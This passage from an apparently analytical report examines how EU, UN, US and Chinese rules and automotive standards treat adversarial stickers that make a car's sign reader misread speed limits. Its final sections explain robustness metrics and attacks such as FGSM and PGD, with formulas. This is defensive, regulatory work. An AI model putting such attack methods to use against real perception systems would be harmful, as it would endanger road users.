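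Article 15 applies to AI systems, whereas most machine-learning research tests models. A system can also include cameras, databases and software that processes the model's output. Nolte and colleagues interpret the article as requiring providers to assess each component and then combine the results. Combining them is difficult. In the simulator experiment on stop signs described earlier, testing the detector alone would have overstated the danger from the original attacks and could understate the danger from attacks designed around the braking distance. Nolte and colleagues acknowledge that components depend on each other and recommend formally describing how to evaluate the whole system, but they leave the method to future work.

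Providers can also influence the result by choosing a particular accuracy metric, as in the earlier example of the speed-limit reader. Nolte and colleagues call for research into this "robustness hacking" and for standards to guide the choice of metric.

### Why Article 15 does not bind carmakers directly

The Act's Annex I lists EU product laws in two sections. AI safety components in Section A products, such as lifts and toys, must meet the high-risk requirements directly if the product needs a third-party assessment. Motor vehicles are in Section B, and Article 2(2) applies only a few of the Act's provisions to Section B products. Article 15 is not one of them. Recital 27 of the Omnibus confirms that AI systems in these products are "for most purposes, not directly subject" to the Act.

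The requirements can still affect cars through vehicle law. Articles 107 and 109 of the Act amend Regulation 2018/858 on type approval and Regulation 2019/2144 on vehicle safety. When the Commission adopts certain detailed rules under either regulation for AI systems that are safety components, it must take the high-risk requirements into account, including those in Article 15. Carmakers have to comply only with the resulting rules.

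"Take into account" leaves the Commission considerable freedom. Recital 44 of the Omnibus describes how the same mechanism works in aviation, where the Commission considers the requirements in light of the sector's technical and regulatory characteristics, without interfering with existing authorities and approval procedures. For cars, the Commission could presumably decide that an existing vehicle rule deals with a risk, or write a narrower rule. Recital 27 sets a stronger expectation, that sectoral laws will incorporate requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15 "in due course". But recitals are not strictly binding, and this one gives no date.

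The EU has made a firmer commitment for machinery than for vehicles. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so Article 15 will no longer apply to it directly. However, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Vehicles have no such deadline, so an authority approving a new car in 2029 might still have no rule derived from Article 15 to apply.

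This arrangement is defensible because vehicle authorities already assess braking, steering and cybersecurity, and a second approval under the AI Act could repeat much of that work or contradict it. But the arrangement protects road users from attacks on perception only if the vehicle rules cover those attacks.

A car's lane-keeping system may well count as high-risk under Article 6, but Article 2(2) keeps Article 15 from applying to it directly. Summaries of the law can blur this difference between classification and obligation. *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, from ERTICO, a European partnership for intelligent transport, gives "vehicle safety components" as an example of systems whose high-risk obligations begin on 2 August 2028, which can give the impression that carmakers face Article 15 from that date.

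Under the Omnibus, Member States may now allow real-world tests of Section B systems to check whether they meet Articles 8 to 15. A country that does so must adopt detailed rules for the tests and notify the Commission before implementing them. A manufacturer could therefore test a perception system against Article 15 before any vehicle rule requires it.

### Which systems count as safety components?

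The exemption for vehicles does not apply to roadside systems. Annex III directly covers AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of road traffic, so a roadside system's classification depends on whether it counts as a safety component.

The Omnibus narrowed the definition. Under recital 7, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems intended only for user assistance, convenience, automation or service efficiency do not qualify. A camera system that detects stopped cars in a tunnel and closes a lane would probably qualify. A system that only counts vehicles to improve signal timing probably would not, and number-plate cameras used only to collect tolls also seem to fall outside the definition.

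This gives weight to the provider's own description of its product. A company might market an incident detector as a tool for smoother traffic, even though operators rely on it to protect stranded drivers. The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification, opened for consultation on 19 May 2026, include a safeguard against this. According to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*, an AI system could also be a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property, whatever its stated purpose. The draft applied this reasoning to lane assistance in vehicles, but it predates the final Omnibus, so the Commission will have to align its examples with the new definition.

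The definition of "safety component" also matters for cars, because Articles 107 and 109 concern only AI systems that meet it. A sign reader that controls the car's speed is more likely to be treated as having a safety function than one that only displays the speed limit, which might count as user assistance.

Under Article 6(3), a system listed in Annex III is not considered high-risk if it meets certain conditions and poses no significant risk. A provider that decides its system qualifies for this exemption must document the assessment before selling the system, and national authorities can ask to see it.

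### When the requirements apply

The high-risk requirements were due to apply in August 2026 for Annex III and August 2027 for Annex I. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed both dates because standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Example | Part of the Act | Does Article 15 apply directly? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera system that detects stopped cars in a tunnel | Annex III, road traffic | Yes, if it is a safety component | 2 December 2027 |
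| Camera system that only counts cars for signal timing | Probably outside Annex III | Probably not | None |
| AI safety component in a lift | Annex I, Section A | Yes, if the lift needs a third-party assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| AI safety component in a construction machine | Annex I, Section B | No, but the Machinery Regulation must adopt matching requirements | By 2 August 2028 |
| Sign reader in a type-approved car | Annex I, Section B | No, only through later vehicle rules | No date |

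According to Recital 39 of the Omnibus, a provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date may keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design remains unchanged. A tunnel camera that first goes on sale in November 2027 could qualify. The Act as adopted in 2024 set a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which include many traffic systems.

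A significant design change ends this grace period. If retraining a network to resist a new attack counts as such a change, the provider would have to bring the whole system into compliance. Some providers might then postpone the retraining, leaving the older system easier to attack.

### The state of the supporting standards

Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail that Article 15 lacks. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to prepare them by 30 April 2025, including specifications for robustness and cybersecurity. Tamponi and colleagues note that the Commission explicitly recognised in its request the need for a range of technical options to suit a system's purpose, but that the planned standards did not yet provide that range.

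The work was still unfinished in October 2025, when the two bodies took what they called exceptional measures. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes a small group that would complete six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to make the standards available by the end of 2026. If a draft does well in the public enquiry, the bodies can skip the formal vote and deal with comments in the next version. This saves time, but the first version may contain faults that commenters have already pointed out. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness in the process.

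The robustness standard began as half of prEN 18229-2, a draft on accuracy and robustness. Comments on that draft closed on 6 January 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry from the Serbian standards institute (ISS). ISS also reports that, at an earlier stage, Part 1 of the series covered logging, transparency and human oversight together.

These subjects now have separate documents. Part 1 covered only logging when it went to enquiry in May, according to CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). By July, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, listed Part 2 as transparency and Part 3 as human oversight. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists Part 4 as accuracy. Robustness is now Part 5, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry gives 4 August 2026 as the project's start date. DIN's entry for Part 2 still has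 the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", but describes a standard on transparency.

None of these entries includes a reason for the split. The five parts follow the order of the AI Act (Article 12 covers logging, Article 13 transparency, Article 14 human oversight, and Article 15 accuracy and robustness), so the committee may have wanted a separate document for each requirement. It may also have wanted to publish the finished parts without waiting for the others. Both explanations are guesses, though either would fit the pressure to move faster.

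The timetable for Part 5 is tight even if it reuses text from the old draft. The cybersecurity standard went to enquiry in May 2026 and is due to be published on 12 January 2027, about eight months later. At the same pace, the robustness draft would have to reach enquiry by about April 2027 to be published before the requirements take effect for traffic systems in December 2027. The Commission would then have to cite it in the Official Journal before complying with it gave a presumption of conformity.

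### What the cybersecurity draft covers

If Nolte and colleagues are right about Article 15, the cybersecurity standard is the more important document for adversarial stickers. CEN-CENELEC's draft prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence – Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, is intended to support paragraph 5 of the article. It has sections on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling adversarial attacks. Its testing chapter covers the choice of relevant attacks, assumptions about what the attacker knows, and acceptance criteria. The general frameworks lack these elements of a threat model and a pass mark.

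The draft also covers organisational solutions, so it partly fills the gap that Nolte and colleagues found in paragraph 5. It accepts that no provider can eliminate every risk. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider can use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. This flexibility is useful for new technology, but two providers could follow the same standard and offer quite different levels of protection.

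The draft's definition of an adversarial example fits road signs poorly. It requires a "small perturbation compared to a typical or expected input" that causes significantly different, unwanted behaviour. Under the AI Act, an adversarial example is an input designed to cause a mistake, with no limit on the size of the change. A sticker that covers a fifth of a sign could therefore qualify under the Act but not under the draft. The draft's separate definition of model evasion would still cover the sticker, because it includes any attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on specific inputs. The draft may still change, and dropping the word "small" from the definition would avoid the problem.

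Portail Qualité also lists prEN 18281, on evaluation methods for accurate computer vision systems. It is more relevant to traffic cameras than the general standards are, although its title refers to accuracy and not robustness. A separate international series, ISO/IEC 24029, covers the robustness of neural networks.

Article 96 of the Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying the high-risk requirements, including Article 15, but as of October 2026 it appears not to have published any on Article 15 itself. The Omnibus adds a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines that help companies with Annex I products apply the Act alongside their sectoral rules.

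### Spain's interim advice

Until the standards are ready, providers can turn to national guidance. AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, has published a non-binding guide to robustness that came out of the country's regulatory sandbox, a programme in which companies try out compliance under official supervision. The agency advises providers to choose robustness metrics, document them and their thresholds, verify and validate the system against the metrics, monitor it in use and prepare backup plans. It also advises that the system be able to stop in a controlled way if it cannot guarantee adequate robustness.

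AESIA divides robustness into several properties. Stability and sensitivity concern how much the output may change when the input changes. Relevance concerns how strongly each input affects the output, so that a person can check whether the system relies on the right features. For a sign reader, this check could reveal that the network relies more on the pole than on the number. Reachability concerns whether a system that acts repeatedly in an environment can reach its goals and avoid states of failure. An example, not taken from AESIA, is a car that must stop before a line.

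The guide also distinguishes local robustness, which covers variations around a particular input, from global robustness. In its example, an image classifier must still recognise a car when the image is rotated by 5 degrees. AESIA warns that such a result applies only to the images tested and recommends extending the tests as far as possible.

Its sensitivity example is software that detects false reports. The provider takes equal numbers of true and false reports, randomly changes 5% of the words and checks whether the classification stays the same. A similar test for a sign reader would randomly alter 5% of the pixels. This would be a sensible check for ordinary disturbances but a poor one for attacks, because moderate random changes exposed very few of the vulnerable images in the traffic-sign experiments described earlier.

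AESIA says cybersecurity contributes to robustness, because protection against adversarial attacks helps keep a system accurate. This view is closer to the 2019 ethics guidelines than to the strict division between robustness and cybersecurity that Nolte and colleagues find in Article 15. It is also more practical for a sign reader, since the same engineers will probably have to deal with both adversarial and ordinary stickers. But a provider that follows only the robustness guide's random test would still have to add its own attacks.

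The guide cites prEN 18229-2 as the future basis for assessing accuracy and robustness, but that number now belongs to the standard on transparency, and robustness has moved to Part 5. AESIA has promised to update the guide after the Omnibus and as standards develop.

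## How do vehicle safety and cybersecurity rules treat attacks on perception?

Carmakers follow separate rules for safety and cybersecurity, and neither set fits well when someone alters a road sign to mislead a car. The safety standards mainly cover accidental failures and technical limits, but a person who puts a printed pattern on a sign acts deliberately. The cybersecurity rules mainly cover attacks on a vehicle's electronics, and this person never touches the car.

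Suppose an adversarial pattern makes a car's camera read a 50 km/h sign as 80, and the sign-following cruise control speeds up. Nobody has broken into a computer, and every component works as built. This case fits most naturally under the cybersecurity rules, although their wording leaves room for doubt. The EU's binding test for reading speed limits does not include signs with such patterns.

### Faults and technical limits

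ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a car's electrical or electronic systems, such as a broken camera cable or a programming mistake that swaps two sign labels. Engineers assign each hazard an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which determines how rigorously they must develop and test the parts involved.

The camera delivers a sharp image of the altered sign, and the network applies the weights it learned. If an engineer called the network's weakness a design fault because training left it there, nearly every mistake by a neural network would also be a fault. ISO 26262 gives little guidance on finding such faults. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) notes that the standard does not explicitly mention deep neural networks.

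ISO 21448 covers functions that are unsafe although nothing has failed, a field called safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). Simkin (2023), in *AI and Functional Safety*, traces such hazards to either an inadequate specification, such as one that overlooks a type of sign used only at roadworks, or a component that does not perform well enough, such as a camera that cannot read a sign against low sun. Pavlitska and colleagues find no explicit mention of deep neural networks in this standard either, though it has an annex section on machine learning.

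The altered sign is similar to the case of the camera in low sun, because in both the network is not good enough to interpret the image it receives. If peeling paint produced the same pattern, engineers would handle the error under ISO 21448. But that standard excludes cybersecurity threats, so they first have to decide whether a deliberate pattern is one. As under Article 15 of the AI Act, identical images can fall under different rules depending on who made them and why.

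The reason for the distinction is practical. Engineers can estimate how often low sun or peeling paint occurs on the roads where a car will drive, and accept a small risk if the condition is rare. They cannot do this for an attacker's pattern, because the attacker chooses the place and may pick the one where an error does the most harm. But the same weakness in the network may make it vulnerable to both, so a team that finds it through ISO 21448 has a reason to tell its security colleagues.

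### Is a pattern on a sign a cyberattack?

ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, is built around threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). Engineers list what they need to protect, work out how an attacker could harm it, and rate the impact and feasibility of each attack. The method can cover attacks made without entering a network. Pavlitska and colleagues cite work by Ghosh and colleagues that applied TARA to vehicle perception and included attacks on traffic signs. In their own assessment, Pavlitska and colleagues also treat a crafted object in front of the camera as a threat.

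ISO/SAE 21434 therefore covers the altered sign, provided the company identifies it as a threat. The standard describes a process and sets no limit on how often a sign reader may fail under attack, so certification would protect the SMIRK brake described earlier only if the supplier's list of threats included misleading images.

The binding counterpart is *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle forum drafts regulations that many countries outside Europe also apply. R155 covers cars, vans, buses, lorries, trailers and light vehicles such as motorcycles if they contain at least one electronic control unit.

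To get approval under R155, a manufacturer first needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, valid for up to three years. It must then carry out an "exhaustive risk assessment" for each vehicle type and treat the risks it finds. The authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the security measures on a vehicle, concentrating on the high risks. The authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer has not considered all the threats listed in the regulation's Annex 5.

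R155 describes cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and whether the altered sign counts as such a threat depends partly on how broadly that definition is read. A narrow reading excludes the sign, because a pattern on a metal plate does not threaten any electronic component. The definition can also be read broadly enough to include it, because the pattern exploits a weakness in the camera and its computer, which are electronic components.

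Other parts of the regulation support the broad reading. R155 defines a threat as a potential cause of an unwanted incident that may result in harm, without mentioning unauthorised access. The manufacturer must also consider "other relevant threats" besides those in Annex 5. The annex itself lists manipulation of the information a sensor collects, and its example, using a magnet to tamper with a gearbox sensor, doesn't involve breaking into a computer.

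But the magnet acts on the car, and Annex 5 lists it under physical manipulation of the vehicle's systems. A manufacturer could reasonably argue that a sign belongs to the road authority, so the annex does not cover it. The broad reading is still more convincing, because the definition also refers to protecting vehicles "and their functions", and cruise control is a function. R155 provides a way to settle this without an amendment. Approval authorities must share their assessment methods and minimum performance levels in a common database, and if they cannot resolve their differences, a UN working party agrees on a common interpretation.

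Even then, the regulation would not guarantee a particular level of resistance. The authority tests whether the manufacturer has implemented the measures it documented. If the only measure is to compare each sign with a digital map, the authority can confirm that the comparison works, but it does not have to measure how often the comparison misses altered signs.

R155 has an advantage over a single test before sale because it requires manufacturers to keep monitoring threats to vehicles already on the road, reassess whether their measures still work, and deal with threats that require a response "within a reasonable timeframe". On the broad reading, a carmaker would have to assess a new sign attack when researchers publish it, even if the affected cars were approved years ago.

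### How ISO/PAS 8800 derives safety requirements

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. The specification extends ISO 26262 to malfunctions of AI systems and ISO 21448 to their technical limits. ISO already lists it as due for revision.

The derivation starts with a hazard analysis of the whole vehicle, which is done outside the specification, under ISO 26262 or ISO 21448. In the example, this analysis might conclude that the car must not speed up in response to a wrong speed limit. The engineers then decide how much of this goal the AI must achieve and how much they can leave to other parts, such as the map or a cap on acceleration.

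ISO/PAS 8800 starts from the AI's part in vehicle safety and provides a causal model for tracing a dangerous output back to its root causes. For example, a network might misread a speed limit because it was trained on too few worn signs. Engineers use this model to derive safety requirements and measures to reduce the risk. They specify more exactly which inputs the system must handle, restrict how often harmful errors may occur, and choose metrics and thresholds. For the sign reader, a project might count only speed limits read too high as harmful errors, because a limit read too low would make this car slow down.

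The specification therefore involves thresholds, but each project sets its own. ISO explains that it can't set detailed requirements that would ensure an acceptably low risk, because the uses of AI and their safety requirements vary too widely and the technology changes too quickly. It instead asks the developer to argue, with evidence, that the AI in the specific project is safe enough. The developer has to re-evaluate this assurance argument periodically while the vehicles are in use, and may need to retrain the network and have it approved again.

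ISO/PAS 8800 leaves the choice of numbers to each project, which is a reasonable way to cover both a parking camera and a driverless taxi in one document. However, it weakens the usual defence of general AI frameworks, that each industry will supply the missing numbers, because ISO/PAS 8800 is the car industry's own document and doesn't supply them. A carmaker choosing between two traffic-sign recognition systems therefore has to compare the suppliers' arguments as well as their results.

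ISO/PAS 8800 uses the AI definitions in ISO/IEC 22989 unless they conflict with safety-specific ones. It therefore starts from the "any circumstances" definition of robustness discussed earlier, which each project narrows by defining the inputs that the system must handle. If a project includes only signs that meet the national standard, a network can satisfy every robustness requirement and still misread the altered sign. Pavlitska and colleagues credit ISO/PAS 8800 with the most comprehensive guidance on the risks of machine learning, including robustness tests, redundancy and data augmentation (adding altered copies of images to the training data).

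The document does not clearly cover deliberate attacks. According to ISO, it addresses undesired behaviour caused by inadequate AI outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors. Misreading the altered sign is certainly an inadequate output, so an engineer can include it. But none of the main clauses or annexes is about attacks or cybersecurity, so an engineer who works through them in order may never consider an attacker.

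ISO/TS 5083 links safety and cybersecurity more closely for automated driving. Simkin describes it as guidance on developing and validating vehicles at levels 3 and 4, where the system does the driving under certain conditions, with cybersecurity considered at every step. Its Annex B applies ISO/PAS 8800 to such vehicles and was titled "Safety and cybersecurity for AI" in Simkin's 2023 overview. The guidance would not cover the car in the example, because cruise control that follows signs is driver assistance.

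### Which documents cover which weaknesses

Pavlitska and colleagues compared nine standards and laws with five weaknesses of neural networks:

- poor generalisation, when a network fails on situations unlike its training data;
- inefficiency, when it needs more computing power than a car can easily provide;
- lack of explainability, when nobody can trace why it gave an answer;
- lack of plausibility, when it confidently reports something impossible, such as a pedestrian floating in the air;
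- lack of robustness, which includes vulnerability to adversarial attacks.

They conclude that the existing documents do not fully cover these weaknesses. In their comparison, ISO 26262 covers none of the five, while ANSI/UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, covers all of them. UL 4600 names adversarial vulnerabilities as a problem and requires developers to justify their safety claims rigorously. This makes it the clearest of the safety standards on attacks, but it is voluntary and applies to autonomous vehicles, not to ordinary cars with a sign reader.

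In this comparison, the robustness category includes any loss of performance when the input changes, so a standard that deals only with fog and dirt, and not with attacks, could qualify.

| Document | Status | Main subject | The altered sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Voluntary | Malfunctions | Outside, unless the network's weakness counts as a design fault |
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary | Hazards without a malfunction | Covers the weakness, but excludes cybersecurity threats |
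| ISO/SAE 21434 | Voluntary | Cybersecurity engineering | Covered if the company identifies the threat |
| UN R155 | Binding where countries apply it | Approval of vehicle cybersecurity | Probably covered, but the definition is open to dispute |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Safety of AI in vehicles | Covers the wrong output, with no clause devoted to attacks |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary | Safety of autonomous products | Identifies adversarial vulnerabilities, but does not apply to driver assistance |

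### The EU test for reading speed limits

None of these documents specifies how many signs a car must read correctly. EU law comes closer because it requires new cars to have intelligent speed assistance (ISA), which shows the current speed limit and either warns a driver who exceeds it or limits the car's speed. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets out how ISA must perform and how to test it.

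One test checks whether the car can recognise signs that are missing from its map, such as temporary limits at roadworks. A technical service, the organisation that carries out approval tests, selects at least three different signs, including an electronic one. The car drives past each sign faster than the limit and must display the right number within 2 seconds of passing it. It has to get every sign right, but a system that misreads one sign in ten would still have a 73% chance of passing a three-sign test (0.9³), assuming its errors are independent.

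A second test takes place on public roads over 400 km, or slightly less if the results have stabilised. Urban roads, rural roads and motorways must each make up at least a quarter of the route, and at least 15% of the distance must be in darkness. The result is a share of distance:

correct distance (%) = 100 × (distance driven with the correct limit) ÷ (total distance with an applicable limit)

The car must reach at least 90% overall and at least 80% on each type of road. If a limit applies throughout the 400 km, the system can be wrong for up to 40 km and still pass. A misread sign that governs 500 metres of road lowers the result by only 0.125 percentage points. The formula also counts a missing limit the same as a wrong one, despite the difference in risk explained earlier.

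Map data counts in the road test, so a car with a good map can do well even with a mediocre camera. Such a car may also identify the correct speed limit when a sign has been altered, if the map contains that limit.

Neither test includes an attack. The requirements exclude signs with significant damage that materially affects their appearance, and the European Commission lists vandalism as an example. They also do not apply in fog, heavy rain, snow or direct blinding sunlight, or when leaves or dirt cover the sign. The regulation therefore leaves out much of natural robustness as well as adversarial robustness.

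These exclusions make the tests easier to repeat, and it would be unfair to fail a car for missing a sign that people cannot read either. But many stickers that mislead a network leave the number legible to a driver. A faint pattern might not count as significant damage, because it hardly changes how the sign looks. In that case the car would still be required to read the sign correctly, but no test would show that it cannot.

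A few of the regulation's provisions look relevant to attacks but address other problems. Manufacturers must protect ISA against "simple unauthorised modification", which concerns tampering with the device itself. The system must display a failure warning when it detects a blocked sensor. This could help against a film stuck on the lens, but not against a pattern on a sign, which leaves the camera's view clear. Manufacturers must maintain the required reliability for at least 14 years, but only for the same undamaged signs in the same good conditions.

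The Commission can defend a modest standard because ISA only assists the driver, who remains responsible and can override it or switch it off. If a car uses sign reading only for ISA and misreads 50 as 80, the driver only loses a warning. Misreading 80 as 30 may slow the car unexpectedly, though the regulation caps the deceleration at 3 metres per second squared. The car in the example is more dangerous because its cruise control speeds up to match the sign. ISA rules do not require that feature, but a carmaker can use the same sign reader for it.

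### Automated driving in the EU

A manufacturer may have ISA switch off whenever an automated driving system controls the car's speed, so the 90% threshold need not apply when no person is watching the signs. Separate rules have to cover that case. For fully automated vehicles, the European Commission set them in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) and revised them in March 2026 through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026).

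The EU's 2022 rules set performance requirements for a variety of scenarios and operating conditions, according to In Compliance Magazine's *EU Commission Issues Rules for Automated Driving Systems* (2022). These requirements concern how the vehicle drives, so they are broader than a count of correctly read speed limits. An altered sign would matter under them if it made the vehicle behave dangerously in one of the scenarios. Fully automated vehicles also fall within R155, so the uncertainty over patterns on signs applies to them too.

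### The new UN rules

In June 2026, UNECE's vehicle forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems, as UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules have two parallel texts. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries to incorporate into their own law, whether they use type approval or let manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The forum adopted Regulation No. 26 on 24 June, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

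Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in October 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the participating countries of the draft on 30 July and gave them six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth object, the regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027. It covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and two categories of light vehicle, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), which tracks vehicle regulations.

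The global text requires a manufacturer to run a safety management system and test its vehicles in simulation, on a track and on real roads. The manufacturer must then compile the evidence in a safety case and monitor its vehicles after they go on sale, as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises. This resembles the approach of ISO/PAS 8800, which also centres on a safety argument rather than a list of pass marks.

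The rules do set a general benchmark. *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), an article by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, describes it as safety at least equal to that of a competent human driver, with the aim of avoiding reasonably foreseeable and preventable deaths and injuries. This could cover the altered sign without any reference to cyberattacks. A competent driver who sees a 50 sign with an odd pattern on it still drives at 50, so a system that accelerates to 80 would not meet the benchmark.

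A manufacturer would find it hard to argue that such an attack is not reasonably foreseeable, since researchers have published attacks on signs since 2017. It might have more success arguing that an attack is not preventable if no known defence stops it reliably, although the human driver would have prevented the error by reading the number.

AUTOCRYPT reports that the rules follow the principles of R155 on cybersecurity. The UN working groups were still drafting a guidance document in 2026, with a revised version due in September, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal to change which cybersecurity incidents manufacturers must report, from control units compromised by an attacker to any threat identified to a safety-relevant control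 unit.

The new wording would cover threats that have not yet succeeded, but it still refers to the control unit, so a manufacturer whose cars had misread a series of altered signs could conclude that it had no cybersecurity incident to report. The guidance could remove this doubt by giving altered signs as an example.

### The United States and China

The United States and China do not take part in the UN system of mutual type approval, so the global technical regulation is the relevant text for them. The US Department of Transportation's *Notice and Request for Comment* invited public comment on the proposal. No US federal safety standard sets a test comparable to the EU's for reading speed-limit signs.

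US guidance addresses attacks on perception more explicitly than R155 does. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's 2022 cybersecurity best practices advise manufacturers to consider manipulation of sensor signals, and they specifically mention modified road signs. The guidance clearly treats an altered sign as a cybersecurity matter, but manufacturers are not required to follow it.

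China's national standard GB 44495-2024 sets mandatory cybersecurity requirements for vehicles and has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. Like R155, it sets requirements for both the manufacturer's management system and the vehicle.

### How companies handle the requirements

Many of these rules let the manufacturer choose the threats and thresholds, so much depends on how companies write and update their requirements. Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, interviewed 16 people between March and June 2025. Thirteen worked in the automotive industry, for carmakers, suppliers and data companies, and three were researchers.

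Saeeda and Abraham found that requirements often fall behind the systems they describe. They call this backlog "requirements debt", by analogy with the technical debt programmers build up through shortcuts. For example, a team retrains a network or replaces a camera, but the documents and safety evidence still refer to the older version. Assurance arguments are especially vulnerable to this because their conclusions hold only for the system the developer tested.

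Several interviewees considered robustness essential, but they used the word broadly. One counted it as part of safety, along with resilience and working as intended. Another valued robustness and reliability enough to accept a very slow system. Saeeda and Abraham themselves describe robustness as consistent performance and tolerance of faults in unforeseen situations. An architect said SOTIF concerns adverse situations in which the intended function becomes hazardous. These descriptions fit conditions such as rain or an unusual junction better than they fit deliberate attacks by someone who studies the network.

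Attacks on AI came up under cybersecurity, where one software engineer said that they were getting more attention and that someone could manipulate deep learning models by modifying their weights. An attacker needs access to the model to do that, so even this example involves breaking into a computer or its supply chain. The published findings do not cover attacks that place a pattern in front of a camera.

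This is only weak evidence that companies neglect such attacks. Saeeda and Abraham's interviews covered changing requirements in general and did not set out to ask about adversarial examples. Most of their material comes from the Swedish automotive industry, and a company's security team might have given different answers from its perception engineers.

The interviews offer firmer evidence on how companies judge updates. A machine-learning engineer said that if a new version performs worse in one respect, the main requirement is that a more important improvement justifies it. This is sensible when the team measures everything that matters. But if the team doesn't measure performance under attack, a retrained sign reader could become better at night and easier to fool with a sticker, and the team would record only the improvement.

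## How is adversarial robustness measured, and how do perception models score?

To measure how well a sign-recognition model resists attack, a team has to choose test images, a perturbation budget, an attack and a metric. The choice of attack matters most, because the same model can look nearly perfect under one attack and almost useless under another. International standards on the robustness of neural networks describe how to organise such a test, but they leave the choice of attack to the team.

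### Four measures

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly when an attack tries to change the answer within the budget:

robust accuracy = (images correct both before and after the attack) ÷ (all test images)

The attack success rate describes the same results from the attacker's side. Testers usually leave out the images that the model got wrong from the start:

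attack success rate = (correct images that the attack turns into errors) ÷ (images correct before the attack)

If a model has a clean accuracy of 80% and a robust accuracy of 60%, the attack success rate is 25%, because the attack made 20 of every 80 correct answers wrong. A tester who divides by all the images instead will report 20%.

The definition of success can make a much bigger difference. Targeted attacks usually succeed less often than untargeted ones. For a whole vehicle, success may mean that the car does something dangerous, and none of the original attacks in the simulator experiment on stop signs caused that.

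Robust accuracy depends on the budget, which someone has to choose. The smallest successful perturbation avoids that choice. It is the size of the smallest change that makes the model wrong about a particular image:

r(x) = the smallest ‖d‖ for which f(x + d) ≠ y

Wang, Ai and colleagues trace this measure to Bastani and colleagues, who called it pointwise robustness. Every attack with budget e fails on an image x exactly when r(x) is larger than e.

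Testers usually can't calculate r(x) exactly for a large network, but they can find upper and lower bounds for it. If an attack succeeds by changing each pixel value by up to 6 brightness steps, r(x) is at most 6. If a proof rules out errors for all changes of up to 2 steps, r(x) is more than 2. Testers still wouldn't know whether a change of 4 steps could fool the network.

Certified accuracy counts only the images for which such a proof exists:

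certified accuracy = (images classified correctly, with a proof that r(x) > e) ÷ (all test images)

The true robust accuracy, meaning the share of images that no change within the budget could turn into an error, therefore lies between two measurable figures:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ robust accuracy under a particular attack

A tester may overestimate robustness by only running attacks, or underestimate it by only using proofs.

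### One-step and multi-step attacks

An attacker with full access to a network can calculate its gradient, which shows for each pixel whether making it brighter or darker would increase the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues used against GoogLeNet, calculates the gradient once. It then shifts every pixel by the full budget in the direction that increases the loss:

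x′ = x + e × sign(gradient of L at x)

Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack that Mądry and colleagues used, takes many smaller steps of size a and recalculates the gradient after each one:

next x = clip(current x + a × sign(gradient of L at current x))

The clip operation pulls back any pixel that has moved farther than e from its original value. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) used a budget of 8/255 (8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness) and moved each pixel by 2/255 in each of 100 iterations.

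The small steps help because the loss does not rise in a straight line. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the loss until the change reaches 3 brightness levels, and then lowers it. A one-step attack with a budget of 8 jumps to 8 and may land on a harmless value. A multi-step attack that moves by 2 goes to 2, then to 4, and then turns back because the gradient has changed direction, so it stays near the most damaging value.

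A weak attack overstates robustness because every image on which it fails counts as a success for the model, even if a better attack would have caused an error. The overstatement can be severe if the gradient gives the attacker no useful information, a problem known as gradient masking. For example, if a sign reader rounds brightness values before processing them, a very small change usually has no effect on the output. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, so a gradient attack has no direction to follow, even though a larger change might easily make the system misread the sign.

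### Standard attack suites

Carlini and colleagues published a checklist in 2019 to prevent such mistakes. As *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises it, testers should adapt attacks to the defence, use several kinds of attack, and check that each attack has converged, meaning that more steps would not help.

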